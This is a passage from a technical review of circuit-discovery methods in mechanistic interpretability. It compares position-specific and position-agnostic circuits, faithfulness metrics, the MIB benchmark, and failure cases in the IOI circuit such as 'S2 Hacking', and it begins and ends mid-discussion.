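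A deeper problem is that using a schema means assuming the model processes all tokens in a category the same way. "War" and "Black Plague" are both grammatical subjects, but a model might retrieve a stored end year for the Black Plague and have to compute a plausible one for an unnamed war. The schema would average the two mechanisms together. The mask wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how much a token matters, not what the model uses it for. Rai and colleagues make a similar criticism of circuit discovery in general, which usually doesn't include a check on whether a model processes all the examples in a dataset the same way.

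### Whole turns of a conversation

Labelling every word makes little sense for a long conversation, where researchers may want to know which earlier message led to a response. Larger units are easier to match. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses sentences, averaging the influence of every token in one sentence on every token in another. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses whole turns, each a single message from the user or the assistant.

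Their method describes activations in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Usually it does this for every token separately. Der and colleagues instead average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn T and train the autoencoder on the averages:

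x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ_t x_t

They trained on conversations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 128 features per turn from a dictionary of 32,768. For a 250-token conversation with 10 turns, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 if every token had its own set of 128 features.

Turn-averaged and per-token features also describe different things. In one example, an assistant wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the leading per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, and none was about the mistake.

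In a larger comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which list of feature descriptions covered a turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 88% of their comparisons on average. But their descriptions identified the right text among ten candidates 74% of the time, against 95% for the best per-token lists. Averaging removes details that distinguish one text from another. The coverage result also depends on the judge, since the advantage vanished when Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer.

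For tracing causes, the benefit of turn-averaged features so far is mostly convenience. Der and colleagues wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and per-token features gave almost the same results. They then ran 36,000 interventions to test whether the edge weights predicted the effect of strengthening a feature. The correlations were weaker for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and they fell for all feature types as conversations got longer.

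Der and colleagues average each edge weight over the tokens in a turn, whereas a schema sums over the tokens in a span. Averaging prevents a long turn from getting a high score just for being long, but it also shrinks an effect confined to one token of a 100-token turn to a hundredth of its size. This could matter because, as they note, earlier work found that models concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop after a sentence or the last token of a name. An entire IOI prompt would also fit inside one turn, so matching by turn can't distinguish Mary from John.

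### One graph per prompt

The matching problem disappears if every prompt gets its own graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such attribution graphs by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network that reproduces the blocks' outputs using sparse features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. A node is a feature at a particular token position. They hold the attention weights at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

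A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt.

The resulting graph can be very position-specific. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right place in the acronym.

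Because of this detail, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and the number grows with prompt length. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore manually group nodes with similar functions into "supernodes", such as three features that respond to different uses of the word "digital".

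The original graphs also treated attention weights as fixed, so they could show that information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there, which is especially important for positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns. ACC++, a method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), also traces one circuit per prompt, with components at specific tokens.

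If each prompt has its own graph, positions need to be matched only when someone compares the graphs, but then the features may not match either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They can also compute prompt-independent connections between features, but these cover only effects within one token position, and many of the strongest have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together.

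Most ways of combining the results discard positions again. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) released a tool that pools a feature's scores over rewordings of the same fact, but they did not evaluate it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the highest-scoring components for each prompt and keeps those that appear consistently enough to pass a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for concepts such as toxicity over 100 prompts by checking which features are present. The graphs shared a core but varied outside it, and the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A shared feature could still have a different role in each prompt, because its presence alone doesn't show where it acts.

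*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, offers a compromise. It searches for important features at each position before merging the copies of each feature. Schemas sum within each span before the search, so they can miss a feature whose positive and negative values cancel. Searching before merging avoids this problem. *DifFRACT* also records where each merged feature was active, so a reader can still look up its positions in the original prompt.

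## Does positional resolution make circuits smaller and more faithful?

Haklay and colleagues found that PEAP's circuits match the full model with far fewer edges than position-agnostic circuits. The size of the difference depends on whether an edge active at twelve tokens is counted once or twelve times.

They used GPT-2 small for greater-than, Llama-3-8B for Winobias, and both models for IOI. Winobias tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotypical answer on 64.8% of such prompts.

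For each task, Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them. For IOI and greater-than, they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For Winobias, they kept only prompts where the model gave the biased answer, to find the components responsible for the bias.

To test a circuit, they ablated every edge outside it. In IOI, the replacement values came from the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names. In greater-than, they came from a prompt whose start year ends in "01", which makes almost any end year valid. In Winobias, they were averages over 16 prompts that covered both genders, with and without the stereotype. Haklay and colleagues then calculated two scores:

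soft faithfulness = M(circuit) / M(full model)

hard faithfulness = share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top token

M is the logit difference for IOI and Winobias. For greater-than it is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

The two scores can differ. If a circuit scores "Mary" above "John" by the same margin as the full model does but ranks "the" above both, its soft faithfulness is 1 and its hard faithfulness is 0. Hard faithfulness can also be stricter than the task. If the start year is 1741 and the full model's top answer is "45" but the circuit's is "44", the prompt counts as a failure even though both answers are valid.

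### Results on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against the number of edges in a circuit, from about 32 to 131,000 in GPT-2 small and from about 2,000 to 8 million in Llama-3-8B. In all four combinations of task and model, position-specific circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-general ones. Haklay and colleagues report "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" for the greater-than task.

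The source of the schema mattered less. For greater-than, the schema that Claude wrote with the saliency mask did about as well as the human one, while the one without the mask did worse in small circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the automatic schemas came close to the human one. In Llama-3-8B, they were slightly ahead in the main experiment, but Haklay and colleagues saw no significant difference between the three schemas across repeated runs. All three beat the position-agnostic circuits. On Winobias, the mask helped consistently, though circuits from the human schema tended to reach the same faithfulness with fewer edges.

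On Winobias, soft faithfulness first fell sharply as the circuits grew from very small sizes, because the circuits began to favour the correct answer while the full model favoured the biased one. Only larger circuits reproduced the bias. The effect was stronger in the position-specific circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but did not examine them. Anyone who inferred the model's algorithm from one of these small circuits would conclude that the model resolves the pronoun correctly.

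Haklay and colleagues tested the circuits on new prompts with the same sentence templates as the prompts used to find them. They drew both sets of 500 at random from the same data, which has one template for greater-than, 15 for IOI and 33 for Winobias. Each IOI template would appear about 33 times in each set. The results therefore show that the circuits work for new names, years and professions, but not that a circuit found with some templates works on others.

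### What counts as one edge

In GPT-2 small, each attention head receives a query, a key and a value edge from every earlier component, and each MLP block and the final output receive one edge from every earlier component. This gives 32,491 edges in total. A position-agnostic search has to make one choice per edge, however long the prompt is.

PEAP's graph has a copy of each edge at every token, plus the edges inside attention heads that connect one token to another. A greater-than prompt has 12 tokens, and therefore 78 pairs of positions in which the second can attend to the first or to itself. With 144 heads and three edges per pair, the total is

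12 × 32,491 + 144 × 3 × 78 = 423,588

A position-agnostic edge can therefore count as one choice or as 12 active copies:

| Where the model needs the edge | Position-agnostic: choices | Position-agnostic: copies | Position-specific: choices | Position-specific: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| All 12 tokens | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If we count copies, the position-specific circuit is never larger. If we count choices, it is never smaller.

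Haklay and colleagues almost certainly count an edge's copy at each position separately when they measure position-agnostic circuits, though they do not say so outright. They define the graph with a separate component at every token, average circuit sizes over prompts of different lengths, and write that in a non-positional circuit "the same edges must be included at all positions".

Counting an edge's copy at each position separately multiplies the size of a position-agnostic circuit by 12 on greater-than and by about 16 on a typical IOI prompt. This has a large effect at the left end of the curves, where circuits are smallest. A greater-than circuit with 256 edges can include at most 21 position-agnostic edges, which is very few for a model with 144 heads.

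If "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of 100, a factor of 12 leaves a saving of about eight times to explain. The edges inside attention heads could account for the rest. A position-agnostic circuit leaves a head's attention intact between all pairs of tokens, which is 3 × 78 = 234 edges per head on a greater-than prompt. A circuit with 50 position-agnostic edges and 20 heads would then have 50 × 12 + 20 × 234 = 5,280 edges, more than 100 times the 50 choices. The paper doesn't compare circuits by number of choices, so we can't tell how much of the saving would remain in that comparison.

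Counting copies is still reasonable. All 12 copies of the edge are active during the test, so the count measures how much of the model's computation the circuit leaves running. Counting choices instead measures the length of the circuit's description, which Miller and colleagues mention as one standard for simplicity. The results by that standard are mixed. Picking one edge out of 32,491 takes about 15 bits of information, and picking one out of 423,588 takes about 19. The position-specific description is therefore slightly longer but much more precise for an edge that matters at a single token. If the edge matters at all 12 tokens, the position-specific description takes about 224 bits instead of 15.

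Position-specific circuits are also guaranteed some advantage in principle. Every position-agnostic circuit is a position-specific circuit that includes all the copies of each of its edges. If copies count separately toward size, the best position-specific circuit of a given size is therefore at least as faithful as the best position-agnostic one. A real search might not find that circuit, because PEAP relies on estimated scores and adds edges greedily. The experiments therefore show that the estimates are good enough to find which copies a circuit can do without.

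The two methods also differ in ways unrelated to position. The position-agnostic baseline is plain EAP, while PEAP additionally scores the connections inside attention heads and recomputes the softmax. Summing PEAP's scores over positions and building a position-agnostic circuit from the totals would isolate the effect of positions.

The small circuits do show at which tokens the model's answer depends on each component. If a greater-than circuit stays faithful when a head is active only at the last token, the variation in that head's output at the other 11 tokens isn't needed for these prompts. The head may still do the same thing at other tokens, as two of the IOI circuit's duplicate-token heads do on random tokens. On a string of 100 tokens followed by the same 100, a position-specific circuit would need a separate set of attention edges for each match, while a position-agnostic circuit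 could list the head once. The position-agnostic description would then be shorter and closer to how the model works.

Haklay and colleagues go further and argue that ignoring positions doesn't make sense even in principle. They cite a proof that transformers can solve harder problems if they generate intermediate tokens before answering. But the proof shows that extra steps of computation help, which doesn't imply that a model uses a different mechanism at each step.

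### Ablating at all tokens or only at some

Faithfulness depends on the measure too. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the activations with, at which tokens, whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. This is how the studies differ on three of the six:

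| Subject of the study | What the researchers ablated or patched | Replacement value | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | From another prompt | All |
| Factual recall (ROME) | Layers | From another prompt | Specific |
| IOI | Heads | Mean | Specific |
| Automated search (ACDC) | Edges | From another prompt | All |
| Python docstrings | Heads | From another prompt | Specific to find the circuit, all to test it |
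| Greater-than | Paths | From another prompt | All |
| Sports players | Paths | From another prompt | Specific |

Suppose a circuit lists each head together with the tokens where it matters. One test leaves these heads intact at every token. Another leaves each head intact only at its listed tokens and ablates it elsewhere. The second test removes more of the model, so one would expect lower scores.

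The docstring circuit helps a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks complete the documentation of a Python function. If the function takes the arguments path, mode and size, and the documentation has already described the first two, the next word should be "size". The original researchers listed a token position for each head but ignored positions when they tested the circuit. When Miller and colleagues enforced the positions, the circuit's scores fell considerably, whether they ablated heads or edges. They conclude that the circuit's heads probably also matter at tokens that the original description leaves out. This fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that their most faithful docstring circuit consisted of whole heads.

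The IOI circuit showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher when the ablation was position-specific. Its heads seem to lower the logit difference when they are active at other tokens. A faithful circuit would also include whatever lowers the logit difference in the full model, so the edge version's score of well over 100% doesn't mean it matches the model better.

The two circuits suggest that adding positions makes a circuit more faithful only if they are the right positions. Researchers chose the positions in both circuits by hand, whereas PEAP selects them by their estimated effects. PEAP is therefore more likely to catch a head that matters at an unexpected token, provided its estimate for that token is accurate.

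Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in the open model Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays. This test shows how much the replacement values matter, but not the effect of token positions, which they respected throughout. Ablating the whole model with average values gives roughly 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing among the three possible sports. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy is 0%, because those values favor a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with those replacements. This doesn't refute the claim of the researchers who found the circuit, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

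Averaging over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's can also change the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the IOI data, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Hard faithfulness avoids this problem because no prompt can count for more than one success.

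The replacement values can also determine whether a circuit includes information about position. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each character of a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "yxzxw" the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each character's position. If researchers replace its value with one from another string, the position stays the same, so the output doesn't change and the edge looks unnecessary. If they replace it with zeros, the position is lost and the edge is shown to be essential.

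Most circuit studies compare prompts with the same positional structure. In the greater-than task, for example, the original and counterfactual prompts have the same words in the same positions, except for the year. An edge that carries only a token's position has the same value in both prompts, so patching it has no effect and a position-specific search will leave it out. The resulting circuit can therefore specify the exact positions where each head acts but omit the edges that carry positional information to it.

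### Benchmarks that leave positions out

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares circuit discovery methods across four tasks and five models. Its circuits do not distinguish between token positions, although all five PEAP authors also worked on it.

The benchmark doesn't score a single circuit per method. It tests circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges and measures the area between their faithfulness curve and the ideal value of 1:

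CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, f is its faithfulness, and CMD stands for circuit-model distance. Lower is better. These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patch of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
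| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Integrated gradients replace EAP's single gradient with several, taken at steps between the counterfactual and the original input. This made a big difference in Qwen but almost none in GPT-2 small or Llama. So plain EAP was probably not an unusually weak baseline for Haklay and colleagues' IOI experiments in GPT-2 small and Llama.

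CMD gives very little weight to small circuits, so scores of 0.01 to 0.03 don't show that position-agnostic circuits have little room for improvement. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness with up to 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 2% onwards would score about 0.015. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 position-agnostic edges, or 3,900 if each edge is counted once per position in a 12-token prompt. Shrinking circuits that are already below that size, even by a lot, would barely change the score, even though small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand.

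Whole components have a similar counting problem. To compare circuits of different kinds, Mueller and colleagues count each component as all of its outgoing edges. They suggest that circuits made of whole components score badly because each component adds so many edges to the count. Position-agnostic edges are at the same disadvantage when each one counts as 12 copies. In both cases, a method that selects large units will look inefficient if the count uses smaller ones.

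Mueller and colleagues measure size as a share of all edges, which would make the comparison a little easier to interpret. If we ignore the edges inside attention heads, a position-agnostic circuit with 1% of the edges has the same share whether we count each edge once or once at each of 12 tokens. A position-specific edge at one token would count as a twelfth of an edge. This share still measures how much of the model is active and doesn't measure how many choices went into the circuit.

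The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit for IOI. Haklay and colleagues argue that position-specific circuits have better precision and recall, but faithfulness can't establish either, because a faithful circuit may still include edges that the model doesn't need. Researchers can check every edge against the known circuit. To check positions too, they would also need to know at which tokens the model uses each edge.

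In another part of the benchmark, researchers look for where a model stores a particular piece of information, and token positions do matter there. In a multiple-choice prompt, for example, a longer question moves the correct option to a later position. Mueller and colleagues therefore let each method refer to a role, such as "the correct answer's letter", and find the matching token in each prompt.

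Later work has improved position-agnostic circuits in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects on the model both worked particularly well.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also includes or excludes each edge at all positions at once, but it separately checks where the edges act. For five models, it recomputes the attribution scores at each of five token positions, then compares how the scores of edges shared by two circuits are distributed over those positions. The distributions were slightly more similar when both circuits came from the same group of inputs than when they came from different groups. This suggests that a model may use the same edge at somewhat different tokens for different inputs, which a position-agnostic circuit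 can't show. However, the check relies on attribution scores, and the paper did not repeat the circuit search with a separate decision for each position.

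## Can a circuit's fixed positions give away the answer?

In the IOI task, S2 is the second mention of the subject, whose name is the wrong answer. A circuit that keeps its duplicate-token heads only at S2 therefore relies on a label that researchers assigned knowing which name was wrong. This restriction hardly matters on ordinary IOI prompts, because only the subject's name repeats and the heads would find no duplicate at the other names. But Nainani and colleagues found that it matters a great deal when both names repeat.

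### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

Because the algorithm attributed to GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice, it should have nothing left to output on a prompt like this:

- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to

Wang and colleagues had already tried prompts of this kind on the full model. Adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again cut the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that mentioned the subject again left the logit difference at 3.64, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. The drop fits the algorithm, but the algorithm can't explain why the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future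 work.

Nainani and colleagues ran the model and the circuit on two prompt variants. The indirect object appears twice before the blank in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts.

| Measure | Base IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

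The circuit does the task well on these prompts, but it is meant to explain the model, which does worse on them. From the base task to TripleIO, GPT-2 small's logit difference falls by 65%, while the circuit's rises by 2%. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that repeating Mary's name has almost no effect on the model.

This kind of failure doesn't show up in some common scores. For example, the area under the faithfulness curve goes up whenever a circuit outperforms its model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows a case in which a curve that rises late and overshoots scores better than one that rises early, both on this measure and on *MIB*'s circuit-model distance. The paper proposes giving small circuits more weight and testing whether removing the circuit disrupts the target task more than other tasks.

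A faithfulness above 1 doesn't by itself show that positions are the problem, because a circuit can also exceed 1 when it lacks components that lower the model's score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles ambiguous sentences. Nainani and colleagues had to trace the signal through the heads to find out why faithfulness exceeded 1 in IOI.

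### S2 Hacking

They call the cause "S2 Hacking". In the original circuit, S2 is the only input token with paths into the duplicate-token heads, and the ablation cuts the paths from every other token. Here is what that does to the example prompt:

| Stage | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads at the second "Mary" | Signal a repeated name | Average output, no signal |
| Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" | Signal a repeated name | Signal a repeated name |
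| S-inhibition heads at the last token | Can pick up both signals | Can pick up only John's |
| Name-mover heads at the last token | Have some reason to avoid each name | Have a reason to avoid only John |

The duplicate-token heads attend to any earlier copy of the current token, regardless of whether it names the giver, John, so in the full model the second "Mary" should trigger them too. On such prompts, Wang and colleagues also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the indirect object as well as S2.

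In the circuit, the ablation has already removed the competing signal, and the replacement values sharpen the contrast. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated, so ablating a duplicate-token head at the second "Mary" gives it the output it would produce if no name were repeated. The later heads then receive a clear signal that John is the only duplicate, and the circuit answers "Mary".

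Nainani and colleagues traced this effect from duplicate-token head L3H0 and induction heads L5H5 and L5H9 to S-inhibition head L8H6. All four heads belong to the original circuit and behave roughly as the original paper described. The circuit gets the answer right for the wrong reason, because the list of positions partly determines which name it picks.

This doesn't explain how the full model handles two duplicated names. Something must still favour the second "John" over the second "Mary", and it could be the S-inhibition heads' attention, which Wang and colleagues say they don't understand.

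### Repairing the circuit

If the missing signal at "Mary" is the problem, restoring it should bring the circuit's behavior closer to the model's. Nainani and colleagues added paths from different input tokens into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads and measured the faithfulness of each version. Faithfulness was highest when the paths came from exactly the tokens their explanation predicts: S2 and the second "Mary" on DoubleIO, and S2 and both later mentions of "Mary" on TripleIO.

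| Prompts | Heads | Edges | Faithfulness before repair | Faithfulness after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 26 | 110 | 0.895 | no repair |
| DoubleIO | 26 | 120 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 26 | 130 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The repair improves the circuit a lot on TripleIO. On DoubleIO, it helps surprisingly little if judged only by distance from 1, because the circuit's score goes from 28.5% too high to 23.5% too low.

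The effect of name order is better evidence for the repaired circuit. On DoubleIO, the full model's logit difference was 2.829 when the indirect object came first and 1.199 when the subject came first. The repaired circuit scored 2.485 and 0.927. Both scores are too low, but the gap between them is 1.56, close to the model's 1.63. Nainani and colleagues connect this order effect to L2H2, one of the two previous-token heads. The repair wasn't designed to produce an order effect, so the match suggests that the circuit now captures part of how the model handles these prompts.

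Nainani and colleagues were almost certain to find that the model reuses every component of the original circuit, because their search started with the 26 original heads and added edges, which guaranteed that all 26 would be in the final circuit. The result shows that these heads are enough to recover a bit more than three quarters of the model's logit difference. It doesn't show that the model needs all of them on DoubleIO, or that no other heads contribute to the rest. A fresh search on DoubleIO prompts, or removing each old head from the repaired circuit in turn, would test the claim properly.

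The count of 26 heads also ignores positions. If we count each head separately at each token, a duplicate-token head at Mary's second mention is a new node, so the position-specific circuit grows, though the model may well be reusing the same head.

### Worst cases without a position mask

Dropping the list of positions, or position mask, may not solve the problem. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested a version of the IOI circuit whose edges connect components without specifying token positions, by searching for prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's.

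Their measure is the KL divergence from the model's probabilities to the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical. It grows quickly when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the model. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 50% and the circuit gives it 0.01%, that token contributes 0.5 × ln(5,000), or about 4.3.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a million pairs of prompts, each with an original prompt and a corrupted one that supplied the replacement values. In one experiment, the two prompts differed only in the information relevant to the task, as in the original circuit studies. In the other, they paired prompts freely, so a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant could receive values from one about a drink in a garden.

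| Task | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python docstrings | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In IOI, the matched average looks reasonable, but the worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above it. In the ten worst matched pairs listed, the model's top output is always the correct name, while the circuit's is always the subject's name. For example, when the prompt mentions "Stephen and Jacob" and Jacob gives away a necklace, the circuit assigns high probability to "Jacob".

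These failures go in the opposite direction from S2 Hacking. On DoubleIO, the position-specific circuit does better than the model, while the version without positions does much worse than the model on some ordinary prompts. Removing the mask therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate circuit.

The replacement values can also interfere. In three of the ten cases, including Jacob's, the corrupted prompt has the subject's name where the original has the indirect object's. The docstring task shows this more clearly. With free pairing, seven of its ten worst pairs use the same corrupted prompt, which describes a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", even though the function it is supposed to document has no such argument.

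The IOI circuit's performance also depends on the object in the prompt, and it did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they didn't identify those parts. The dataset has only eight objects, so others might cause similar failures.

The greater-than circuit held up best. Its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases with free pairing. Those cases mostly pair a late start year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted "01" prompt, which allows almost any answer.

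### Errors that the circuit corrects

A circuit can also answer ordinary IOI prompts correctly where the full model fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 prompts. The original circuit, with its heads restricted to their listed positions, had a faithfulness of 0.956. It chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest, the circuit chose the correct name.

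To find what was missing, they searched for heads to restore at particular positions, such as the indirect object or a certain number of tokens before the end. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement on the model's errors | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
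| Original plus 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

Random extensions of similar structure reached 17.3% to 41.3% on the errors, so the selected additions do more than make the circuit generally worse at the task.

Many of the recovered errors depend on the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced and replaced the information its added heads read from the object with information about a snack. This alone restored the right name in 107 cases. The original circuit can't make these mistakes because its mask leaves out the heads that supply this information. This may also partly explain why the other circuit failed on kisses and necklaces, although neither study tested that connection.

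Restricting heads to fixed positions hid another part of the mechanism. The extension restores five first-layer heads at the indirect object. Two of them, L0H1 and L0H10, are duplicate-token heads in the original circuit, which keeps them only at S2. The indirect object has no earlier copy to detect, but the restored heads, together with later MLP blocks, change how the name-movers find that name. Putting the name-movers' altered keys for this one token into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The other three restored heads aren't among the original circuit's 26, which is another reason to doubt that the model uses only those 26 on difficult prompts.

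The mask is not the only reason a circuit can fail to reproduce the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested an automatically discovered circuit that keeps each edge at every position. It has 6,498 edges, a fifth of GPT-2 small's position-agnostic graph, and it agreed with the model on 99.1% of correct answers but 41.7% of errors. Even a large circuit without position restrictions can leave out much of what causes the model's errors.

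Any test that uses only prompts the model answers correctly will miss this problem. Haklay and colleagues filtered their IOI prompts this way, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) did the same when it evaluated circuits that track which objects are in which box.

### When a mask carries task information

A mask reveals the answer when it separates tokens that the same heads would otherwise treat alike, and the choice between those tokens depends on the answer. Specifying positions isn't enough by itself. Base IOI prompts contain one repeated name for the duplicate-token heads to detect, while DoubleIO prompts contain two, and the mask keeps only the one that helps.

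In this case the mask gives away the name to avoid, which is useful only if later heads avoid it. *Detection Without Suppression* shows that a model can detect the repeated name without avoiding it. During training, models went through a phase in which their IOI accuracy fell below chance. In that phase, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 41% of the time, even though a simple classifier could detect the repeated name from its activations at S2 with 99% accuracy. (The same kind of classifier reached about 89% on an untrained model, so much of that information is present before training.) Replacing S2 with a name that didn't repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 in this phase but lowered it by 4.13 after the model had recovered. A mask that singled out John's second mention could therefore have pushed the model towards John in the earlier phase.

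Circuits that select connections between tokens, as PEAP's do, could give the answer away more directly. Suppose a name-mover head at the last token attends equally to "Mary" and "John" and copies whatever it attends to, so the full head supports both names equally. If the circuit keeps the value edge from "Mary" but ablates the one from "John", replacing John's value with that of an unrelated name, the head supports "Mary" but not "John". The circuit then gets the right answer, "Mary", without any mechanism for choosing between the two names.

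PEAP would keep the edge from "John" if its estimated effect were large enough. The risk is greatest in the smallest circuits, which have room for only a few edges. Haklay and colleagues also use a separate circuit for each order of the names, so for each circuit the right answer always comes from the same place in the list. Their tests therefore can't rule out that some circuits rely on that fixed place.

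One can check this by keeping the mask at the same tokens and changing only which name repeats. If "Mary" replaces the second "John" in the standard example, the right answer becomes "John". A circuit that detects the repetition should change its answer, but one that can only copy from the second token will still output "Mary". The original IOI circuit would probably pass this test, because its duplicate-token heads act at the giver's name in either case and its name-movers can read from both names. It fails on DoubleIO because a new competing name appears at a token where the mask switches those heads off.

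For DoubleIO, the equivalent check is to move the duplicate-token heads from John's second mention to Mary's. If the circuit then prefers John, the mask determines the answer. The same reasoning applies to the box-tracking circuits, whose evaluation exempts "essential" tokens, including objects and box labels, from ablation. This would give away the answer if only the object in the queried box were exempt, but not if every object in the prompt were.

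A stricter ablation can also show how much a circuit depends on parts of the model that a looser test leaves intact. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads but left all MLP blocks intact. Variengien, one of their co-authors, later let information from the prompt enter the circuit only along specified paths to heads at particular tokens, and kept only the direct connections between heads inside it. The average logit difference fell to 22% of the full model's, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points. Variengien still thinks the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but says that many more paths matter and have no concise description.

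Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit's task depends on the ablation used to test it. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas with mean ablation it only has to choose the right name. If the mask also removes the evidence for one of the two candidates, the circuit has even less to do, so we can learn less from a high score about how the model chooses.

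## Do different prompt templates use different circuits?

One of the smallest possible changes to an IOI prompt is to swap the two names in the opening clause:

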